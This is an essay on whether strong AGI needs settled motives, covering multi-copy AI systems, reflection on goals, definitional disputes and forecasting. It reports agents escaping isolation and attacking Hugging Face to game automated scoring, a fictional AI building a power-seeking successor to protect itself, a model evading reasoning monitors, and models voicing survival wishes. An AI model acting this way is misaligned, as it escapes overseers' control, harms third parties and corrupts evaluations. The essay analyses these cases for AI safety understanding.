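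Part of that variation may be common to all the copies on a given day, perhaps because they have all read the same news story about a software failure. If the correlation between any two copies' deviations is ρ, the variance of the average of N copies is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The common part, σ²ρ, pushes every answer in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The rest differs from copy to copy, and averaging over N copies divides it by N.

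| Copies averaged | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 | Variance if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 37 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 30.7 | 90.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 30 | 90 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten copies remove 63% of the variance, and no number of copies can remove more than 70%. Copying doesn't change the bias, whose square is 400, so the expected squared error falls by only 14%, from 500 for one copy to 430 for a million. The correlation of 0.3 is invented. The real one would depend on the question and on how much the copies' contexts overlap.

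Averaging works even less well for aims, because the result depends on what the copies are doing. In the earlier example of successors A and B, the average copy would favour A when most copies were working and B when most were reviewing. If a company lost its research customers, the system's average priorities could therefore change even though no individual copy's priorities had.

Running many copies also makes it likely that rare events will happen to some of them. If one job in 100,000 leads a copy to question its ultimate aims, a million jobs produce about ten such copies. This may not matter if they forget everything when the job ends. But if they can write to a memory that the other copies consult, one copy's conclusion could reach all of them. The copies would then be more alike, and averaging their answers would help even less.

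### How reflection might begin

An AI can start examining its goals through ordinary work, without any interest in philosophy. Suppose a charity asks a copy of the example system to match 4,000 invoices to payments. The copy asks what the work is for, learns that the charity is applying for a grant that covers only last year, and saves everyone time by skipping the older invoices. Asking what a task is for is useful, so developers have good reason to encourage it.

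The copy could ask the same question one level up, about why it should help with the grant application. If the answer is that the charity asked, the copy could then ask why it should do what the charity asks. Developers intend such questions to stop at the user's request, but the copy may see that request as one more subgoal whose purpose is unclear.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* describes a more exact version of this process. An agent's plans form a stack, with its broadest aim at the top and its immediate task at the bottom. Stepping back means dropping the lower items and replanning from a higher one. The paper proposes that an agent should do this whenever replanning from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that steps back sooner wastes time remaking the same plan, and one that steps back later wastes time on a plan it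 will abandon.

The rule also applies to an AI's highest-level aims. Suppose an AI serves its users but would give up that aim if it thought about it carefully. Doing so would change what the AI does next, so under the rule it should reconsider the aim. The better an AI becomes at knowing when to reconsider a plan, the more likely it is to reconsider the aim that kept it safe. The researchers don't expect any AI to follow the rule exactly, since replanning from every level before each action would take a lot of time and computation, but they expect more capable systems to come closer to it.

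An agent with a settled goal normally has good reason not to replace it, but it can still try to clarify it. Training leaves a model's aims spread across its weights, and nobody, including the model, has a precise statement of them. An agent that misunderstands its goal may work hard at the wrong thing, so it has reason to investigate, and what it learns may change how it acts.

Ordinary training may not prevent a model from changing goals. A model that abandons its task in training loses its reward, which discourages such changes. But once the model rarely abandons its task, training has little left to correct, and the pressure fades. The model's resistance to changing goals may then be just strong enough for the situations it met in training and too weak for an unfamiliar one.

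Developers could train a model not to question its ultimate aims, but they would also want it to reason well about subgoals and what users intend, and it is hard to encourage one kind of reasoning while suppressing the other. They could also monitor the model's written reasoning, although a capable model that knew about the monitoring might leave out the important parts. These measures might still delay the problem long enough for the AI to do useful safety research.

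A more basic objection is that understanding a drive doesn't let anyone remove it. A woman can know exactly why she gets thirsty, wish she didn't, and still get thirsty. Developers have used enormous computing power to train models to follow instructions, so this tendency may be just as hard to reason away.

Hunger strikers are a counterexample. They still feel hungry, but they have decided that something else matters more, and some of them die for it. An AI might similarly keep its tendency to obey while acting on a conclusion that overrides it. Hunger strikers are very rare, which suggests that most copies would keep behaving as trained, but with a million copies, even rare exceptions could be numerous.

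### What reflection might change

People often test their values by imagining other situations. Someone about to give a stranger five dollars may wonder what she would do if a hundred more people asked. She is unlikely to wonder how she would spend the national budget, since she will never have to. A system with a million copies has more reason to think on that scale, because any of its habits may affect a million jobs at once.

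Training covers few cases of this size, and several different goals could produce the same behaviour in the cases it does cover. A model trained to be helpful might be trying to do what users ask, do what they would approve of if they knew all the facts, make them feel satisfied, or write answers that a grader would score highly. Any of these goals would lead it to draft a contract well, but whether it told a customer a comforting lie would depend on which goal it had. If the model reflected on such cases, it might commit itself to one goal, which may not be the one its developers intended.

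The way children grow up offers only limited reassurance that a kind AI would choose kind goals. A kind ten-year-old seldom becomes a cruel adult, however much she thinks about ethics in between, but the human brain has mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while a child learns and reasons. Language models don't have these mechanisms, and nobody has shown that training gives them anything equally durable.

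Long conversations have already changed what some models say about themselves. In 2025, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o reported that it had begun describing itself as conscious and wanting to survive. Role-play probably explains much of this, since the users' questions often invited it. The reports show that a model's stated goals can change a lot within one conversation, but they don't show that the model had examined its goals and found better ones.

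### Tests on two older models

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* looked for early signs of the process in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now very old models. It first tested how well the models could identify when to change strategy. They were given quadratic equations that can't be factored neatly and told to begin by factoring, but they could switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. At intervals, each attempt was interrupted and the model was asked whether it should change its approach.

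A model that followed the rule perfectly would say yes just before it switched and no at all other times. GPT-4 came closer to this, saying yes noticeably more often just before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such rise. However, different wordings of the question gave substantially different results, and the researchers had no good way to tell which wording was best.

Another test examined whether models could adapt to what they learned. The models chose repeatedly among three levers whose rewards varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three GPT-4 versions was consistently better than the others, and no model reliably settled on the best lever.

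The last experiment came closest to testing reflective stability. The researchers asked each model to choose between every pair in a set of six cards from *Dominion*, a game in which players buy cards to build a deck. They looked for circular preferences and asked the model whether it wanted to remove any they found. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, which GPT-3.5-turbo didn't always do.

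The researchers conclude that more capable models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences when they examine them. They call the results very preliminary, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The cards are also only a means of winning the game, and a player who corrects a muddled ranking of them still wants to win. The experiment therefore shows GPT-4 revising lower-level preferences, but doesn't show that it would revise its highest-level goal.

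The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's smaller number of circular preferences is also ambiguous. More capable models could be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them. Or they could be moving toward resisting correction, which would appear only when almost no inconsistencies are left.

### Building a successor

The example system's drives could lose their influence through reflection or if the system built a successor. Its speed would let it build one much sooner.

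An argument from early 2023 concerns language models that become AGIs with roughly human minds. Their ideas might be no better than people's, but thinking much faster could by itself give them a decisive lead. At 50 times human speed, they would do 25 years of thinking in six months. They might also have broadly human values, at least until they changed themselves too much or some odd tendency of language models took over.

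AIs with good values would still have to make sure that no later AI caused a catastrophe, which is much harder than having good values. A kind and intelligent AI could build a successor that was neither kind nor controllable, just as people could. Its speed would give it a lead over humans but not over equally fast AIs, and if those were racing to build more powerful systems, it might have to hurry too. If the argument is right, such AIs would soon either start a process that solved the problem or destroy the world by failing to.

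Another participant in the same discussion imagined a stranger future, in which people who understood how stories work could steer powerful language models by treating them as characters. The reply was that human storytellers would be far too slow to influence the AIs before the important decisions were made, because the AIs would do 50 days of thinking for every day a writer took.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) describes Agent-4, an AI whose motives are still a "sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" rather than a simple goal. When Agent-4 considers building a successor that shares its values, it finds that it doesn't know exactly what they are. Some of its preferences may be real goals, while others may be passing urges or habits that were useful for something else. It does have strong drives to learn, grow and keep producing impressive research.

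Agent-4 postpones most of these questions. It designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and remove threats, so that Agent-4 can keep growing in whatever ways it turns out to want. An AI can therefore be undecided about its final goals and still be clear about what it needs in the meantime.

But the plan has a weakness, because Agent-5 needs some way to tell what counts as Agent-4. Protecting Agent-4 exactly as it is now may stop it from resolving its conflicts, while protecting whatever it becomes lets anyone who can change Agent-4 redirect Agent-5. Agent-4 also has to trust that Agent-5 will pursue the goal it is given, a problem that the work on tiling agents tried to solve.

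Some critics also find Agent-4 implausible. In the story, its copies are closely linked and act as one collective, whereas companies can get useful work from copies that never communicate. If a company did run one connected agent for far longer than in training, the agent might behave erratically rather than purposefully. The example system may be closer to what these critics expect, because its copies would have to find one another and agree on a plan before they could build an Agent-5.

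### Copies acting together in July 2026

In July 2026, copies of a model made contact with one another during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

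About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were instances of a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

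The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active in the group soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

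Their cooperation was far from perfect. Some agents changed files that others had asked them to leave alone, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead with it. Another suggested an experiment that would benefit the group but dropped its own attempt because trying it might have made the agent fail its task. Agents with the same weights in nearly the same situation still balanced the group's interests against their own in different ways.

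The incident is strong evidence that copies can act together on a large scale without anyone telling them to. They needed only a shared obstacle and a plan that seemed useful to all of them, not a shared ultimate goal. The example system's copies might likewise cooperate to get, say, more computing power while disagreeing about what to use it for.

However, we can learn little from the incident about the agents' longer-term motives. Everything METR describes is consistent with agents that cared only about passing the test and helping one another do so. The same model might have had no interest in Hugging Face when given other work. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted one another's requests. METR didn't investigate that possibility, how the behaviour arose, whether it fitted a wider pattern,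 or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The copies were reading one another's messages, so we can't infer from the high rate of participation how similarly they would have behaved alone. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it warns that these agents made errors and may have described the behaviour too charitably.

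### Settling, drifting or being replaced

The example system's motives might settle. Suppose a copy wants both to advance science and to help its users, and notices that a later version of itself could drop either aim. If it cares about these aims, it has reason to decide which matters more and to protect that decision, perhaps by writing it into a memory that later copies will read. It might decide through careful comparison or something more like a sudden realisation, but once it had protected the decision, its motives would be much harder to change.

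A sensible agent would check that it had ranked the right things before making the ranking permanent, so trying to stabilise its motives could lead it to change them. In one test conversation in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 suggested, after much prompting about its goals, that it could try to prevent its future self from reinterpreting them. Developers might be able to make use of this by asking an AI that follows instructions to help keep itself that way, but nobody knows whether it would work. Copies could also settle on different motives, which would make the conflict between them permanent.

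A second possibility is that the motives keep drifting. An AI might reflect on its aims and see no need to organise them, just as many people do whatever seems worthwhile at the time. Some people expect AI to remain this way until long after it surpasses humans. Others think the drift can't last, because someone will eventually ask the AI to pursue a goal as effectively as possible, and making that goal permanent would help. With a million copies, such a request would probably come early. But a copy would need access to shared memory or the weights to make its goal permanent, and copies with other goals might object.

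Speed affects how far the motives drift. If a copy's aims shift by small, random and independent amounts, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of shifts, so 50 times as many shifts in a week would take it about 7 times as far. If the shifts all go in the same direction, it ends up 50 times as far away. Copies that drift independently move apart, but their average stays roughly where it was. If the copies share a memory, they may all drift together.

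The third possibility is that a successor replaces the system before its motives settle. Suppose a company takes four months to train the next model. Each copy of the example system can do about 16 years of thinking in that time. If a copy spends only 1% of that on its own motives, it gets about two months of reflection, which may not resolve much. Replacement seems the most likely of the three outcomes for the kind of AI companies build today, which has fixed weights and little memory from one job to the next.

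When a successor is trained, the old model's drives may disappear, or they may survive through training data that the old model wrote or selected. If developers control the training and notice conflicts among the drives, they can try to train the successor differently. If the system builds its own successor, the drives active in the few copies that do the work may matter more than anything the other copies have concluded.

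## Whether motives belong in the definition of strong AGI

The example system is a fast, expert AI with many copies, and its motives conflict until they stabilize or a successor replaces it. Few definitions of AGI would exclude it because of this conflict, but people who use the term "strong AGI" can still require stable motives.

### People as the standard

The simplest argument against requiring reflectively stable motives is that people have general intelligence without them. Most people would change some of their motives if they could. A July 2025 forum post is titled "If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks."

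Requiring strong AGI to exceed human level doesn't weaken the argument much. Suppose engineers could make a million copies of the mind of the lawyer who left her firm to teach, and run them at 50 times normal speed. If speed and number of copies determine whether an AGI is strong, this would be strong AGI, even though the engineers had done nothing to make her aims stable.

People also judge one another's intelligence without checking their motives. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an essay claiming that AGI has arrived and noting that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence". Employers, for example, don't ask applicants to prove that their ambitions would survive a month of reflection. Requiring this of an AI would be a double standard unless AIs differ from people in a relevant way.

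Unlike an AGI, people can't copy or rewrite themselves. In the discussion of *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, a commenter asks whether any humans have general intelligence and, if so, why an AGI wouldn't be like them. One reply is that nearly everyone has it, but the brain has limited computing power and people have little control over their own instincts. An AI might not have either limit, so there is no reason to expect it to stop at the human level.

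People's motives also stay in place because people can't change their instincts at will. A smoker who wants to lose her craving usually has to live with it, but an AI with access to its own weights might remove a similar drive in an afternoon. "As stable as a person" could therefore mean either that the AI would like to change about as many of its motives as a person would, or that its motives change about as slowly as a person's. An AI that can edit itself might meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

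This is a good reason to worry more about unstable motives in an AI than in a person, but a weaker reason to change the definition, because the ability to edit a mind is different from intelligence. Smokers wouldn't become less intelligent if surgeons learned to remove cravings.

### Effects and tests

Another reason to leave motives out is that many of an AI's effects depend only on what it can do. If the example system does a junior lawyer's work for a tenth of the cost, law firms will hire fewer junior lawyers, regardless of what the system would think of its drives if it reflected on them.

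Other effects depend on what the AI tries to do. One of two AIs with identical skills might keep to its assignments while the other breaks into its owner's bank account. Requiring stable motives wouldn't separate them, since the second AI's motives could be more stable than the first's. A definition would have to require good motives to exclude the second AI, and then a dangerous AI could never count as strong AGI.

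Capability is also much easier to test. Researchers can give a model a long programming task and check the result, but they have no established way to test whether it would keep its motives if it could change them. Companies could exploit a law that relied on a condition nobody can check. If a government required a licence for strong AGI and defined it as having settled goals, a company could avoid the licence by pointing out that its model gives contradictory answers about its aims. The law would then exempt systems for having unsettled motives, which may be a reason to watch them more closely.

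The lack of a test for stable motives is a practical problem and may be temporary. An AI's motives may be stable or unstable before anyone can measure their stability, just as water had a temperature before anyone invented the thermometer.

### Coherence and superintelligence

The case for including motives is stronger for superintelligence than for AGI, because a system that undermines its own work achieves less. Suppose 200,000 of the example system's million copies undo the others' work, each as fast as one copy can do it. The other 800,000 lose a quarter of their output, so the system achieves only as much as 600,000 copies working without interference. If half the copies undid the work of the other half, the system would achieve nothing, and few people would call it a superintelligence, however clever each copy was.

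A definition based on results already excludes an AI whose conflicting motives keep it from achieving anything. Genewein and colleagues ask whether an AI can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, and this one couldn't. A separate requirement for coherence would make a difference only to systems that pass this test despite their conflicting motives, and it would be strange to reject those for achieving too little.

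A more fundamental argument is that intelligence can't be measured without a goal. Benson-Tilsen uses "general intelligence" to mean something like Yudkowsky's "cross-domain optimization power divided by inputs". Optimization power is the ability to steer events towards outcomes that rank highly in some order of preference. One way to measure it is to calculate the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieves. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system achieves the best, the share is 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2^10, which counts as 10 bits of optimization power.

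Now suppose the system has two drives that rank the outcomes in opposite orders. The outcome it achieved is the best by the first ranking, so its optimization power is 10 bits. By the second ranking, all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as that one, so its optimization power is 0 bits. The system's own motives don't determine which figure is right.

We can avoid this problem by taking the ranking from outside the system, as Legg and Hutter do in their measure, where the rewards come from the environment. A landlord can judge the example system by the lease it negotiates for him, and a hospital can judge it by how long patients wait. The argument therefore shows that a measure of intelligence needs a goal, but the goal doesn't have to belong to the system or stay the same from one job to the next.

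### Independence that lasts for years

Some writers expect AGI to work without human help, which may require lasting aims. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says the AIs of the time were not AGI, because they were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If people were like those AIs, he says, we could do some parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to give us tasks and keep the project on course.

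Speed makes this kind of independence harder in one respect. Customers, courts and suppliers won't move faster just because the company's founder is an AI, so growing the company might still take five years. In that time, a copy that ran at 50 times human speed throughout would have to keep its aim through 250 years' worth of thinking, which is longer than any person has had to.

However, the company's aim could last even if no copy's aims did. A commenter on the forum post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. But someone could say the Stone Age, since our ancestors had the brains and lacked only the right environment. Someone could also say that humans still can't, because no one alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working plan.

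Whether a system has lasting aims also depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose the example system's copies ran the company from a written charter. The system has a lasting aim if the charter counts as part of it, but may not have one if only the model counts.

An aim can last without being reflectively stable. For example, a founder can run her company for 20 years while wishing she cared less about money. So a definition of strong AGI that requires years of independence also requires aims that last, but not aims the AI endorses on reflection.

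### A dispute about new ideas

Some people who set a high bar for AGI do refer to what happens inside the system, but not to its motives. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen, writing as Tsvi, takes the question of whether AGI is near to be whether AIs can gain ideas "originarily", by working them out themselves instead of copying them. In his example, children largely develop their own concept of a chair and then learn to connect it with the word. The idea doesn't have to be new to the world, so someone who reinvented calculus without having heard of it would count.

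He argued about this with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in an online discussion that ran into 2026. Greenblatt used psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence (knowledge and practised skills) and fluid intelligence (the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems). He thought AIs had a lot of the first and much less of the second. He still expected them to fully automate AI research within about six years and to match the fluid intelligence of top human experts within about nine.

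Benson-Tilsen objected that if today's research methods haven't produced the ideas that fluid intelligence requires, automating those methods might just produce more research without them. Greenblatt could see why his argument looked circular but denied that it was. He thought that a huge amount of research similar to today's would probably succeed, and that AIs could do that research without having very high fluid intelligence themselves.

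When Benson-Tilsen asked what his forecast was based on, Greenblatt attributed about half of it to extrapolating progress towards automated AI research, about a quarter to what large numbers of automated researchers might discover, and about a quarter to extrapolating progress in fluid intelligence itself.

Part of the discussion was about what "AGI" should mean. Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone would talk about AGI that lacked high fluid intelligence. Another participant objected to using "AGI" for strong fluid intelligence, because an AI without it might still outcompete people if it had enough specialised skills. He gave an 80% chance that such an AI could take over, but admitted he had made the number up.

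The rest was about whether AIs can create new ideas. Benson-Tilsen would judge an AI's ideas the way people judge one another's, by whether others use them in science or industry. Another suggested test was whether AIs could turn a pidgin, an improvised second language that adults share, into a full native language, as children do.

Neither test has much to do with stable motives. A scientist can have a brilliant idea during a crisis about what she wants from life, and a chess program whose only goal is to win may have no ideas outside chess. So even if Benson-Tilsen is right about what AGI requires, the example system could be AGI while its motives still conflict, if it can create its own ideas.

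### Separate milestones

One compromise is to stop looking for a single definition. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner (2026) thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general. AI turned out to be far better at some things than others, so it could meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated dates. According to the passages quoted in a forum post of the same name, it once seemed that AI might improve smoothly, like a child going through school to a doctorate, and meet all the definitions at about the same time. Toner advises people who expect AI to change the world suddenly to name the milestone they think will cause the change and explain why.

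Strong AGI could be split into at least three milestones:

| Milestone | What it requires | Whether the example system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Expert work in nearly every field, at a stated speed and with a stated number of copies | Yes, for desk work |
| Independence | Carrying out projects for years without human help | Its description doesn't specify |
| Settled goals | Keeping its main aims even when it can examine and rewrite them | No |

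Separate milestones are better for forecasting dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of the first by 2035, 40% of the second and 20% of the third. If strong AGI requires all three, its probability can't be more than 20%. If she then reads a paper on motives and lowers the third figure to 10%, her forecast for strong AGI has to fall to 10% or less, although she has learned nothing new about when AI will be able to do office work. An economist who saw only the forecast for strong AGI could easily think that she had.

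Greenblatt's two dates are an example of this approach. He also warned that the median of a sum isn't generally the sum of the medians, so adding a typical delay to one milestone's date can give the wrong date for another. Suppose capability is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years, and settled goals are equally likely to follow 0, 1 or 11 years later, whenever capability arrives. The medians are 2 years and 1 year, which add up to 3. But of the nine equally likely totals, four are 3 years or less and five are 12 years or more, so the median total is 12 years.

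A safety threshold has to be reached before the danger arrives, so settled goals are a poor trigger for precautions. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* warns that HLMI, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, will come after the events that deserve attention. Settled goals might come later still, or never. A company that waited for them before isolating its AI from the internet would lack that protection the whole time the AI's aims were changing.

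The same post considers using the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risks of AI can no longer reduce them significantly. That is closer to what matters for safety, but they might lose that ability gradually, and predicting when would require forecasting more specific events.

Even all three milestones together would miss some of these events. If an owner let the example system edit its own weights, its drives would become much easier to change that day, even though the system would be no more skilled or settled. A safety threshold should therefore depend on what an AI can access as well as what it can do. Evidence of settled goals might still help in deciding whether to grant that access, as long as the goals were also good.

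Motives matter most for the third use, predicting behaviour from goals, because an AI with one settled, known goal is easier to predict than one whose drives conflict.

Using one term for all three milestones makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion. Someone might predict strong AGI by 2030 because models are getting better at long tasks, and then assume the system will protect a fixed goal because strong AGI has settled goals by definition. With separate terms, the forecaster would have to give separate evidence for the fixed goal.

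AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argued in 2025 that no capability threshold has any particular significance and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. If so, splitting one threshold into three doesn't make it less arbitrary. This may not matter much for safety rules, since a speed limit of 30 is also arbitrary and still prevents accidents. The objection is more serious for anyone who expects the world to change as soon as AI crosses a threshold.

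### Where the dispute about the word ends

Better evidence about AI may not produce agreement about what "AGI" means. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality that both describe and evaluate, so competent speakers can keep disagreeing about them after they have agreed on the facts. Aguilera Briones claims only that we can't assume more evidence about capability will end the disagreement, not that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. In 2023, for example, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

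Aguilera Briones groups definitions by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacing workers, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching a human profile of mental abilities, or learning new skills efficiently. Those who hold a sixth position decline to choose. Settled motives are not among these achievements, so including them in the definition would add a new kind of requirement rather than make an existing one stricter.

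The paper then applies all six approaches to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The approach based on task performance supports the claim, but the scale of capabilities, the human profile and the measure of learning don't. The economic approach can't settle the question without evidence that AI is replacing workers, and the sixth rules out a verdict. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some results might differ for models from late 2026. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says others need to repeat the exercise.

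The paper also asks who wrote each definition, who profits from it and who can change it. These questions would matter in the licence example, where the company has a financial interest in what counts as a settled goal.

A simple way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Suppose two researchers agree about the example system's skills, speed, number of copies and conflicting drives, but disagree about whether it is strong AGI. Without the term, they can only disagree about which facts deserve a name. Todd similarly says that definitions help us identify important concepts.

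Two researchers who stop using the term "strong AGI" can still disagree about whether an AI's motives will settle within a month or drift for years. They could start to resolve this by letting a smaller model edit itself and observing what it does. Likewise, Greenblatt and Benson-Tilsen could both stop saying "AGI" and still disagree about whether AIs with little originality could discover how to build AIs with more.

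Some disputes about AGI are partly about facts and partly about definitions. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence. Whether the model outperformed people at a particular job was a factual question, but how many jobs amount to "most economically valuable work" depended partly on how they read the definition.

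People's plans should depend on the answers to the factual questions rather than on how "AGI" is defined. A participant in the Greenblatt discussion who briefs policymakers had been telling them that AI companies plan to automate their own research, and that AI able to outmanoeuvre people could follow within weeks or months. He said he would probably stop focusing on this in first meetings if he came to think that automated research was much less likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. Learning that Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" in a narrower sense would give him no reason to change what he focuses on.
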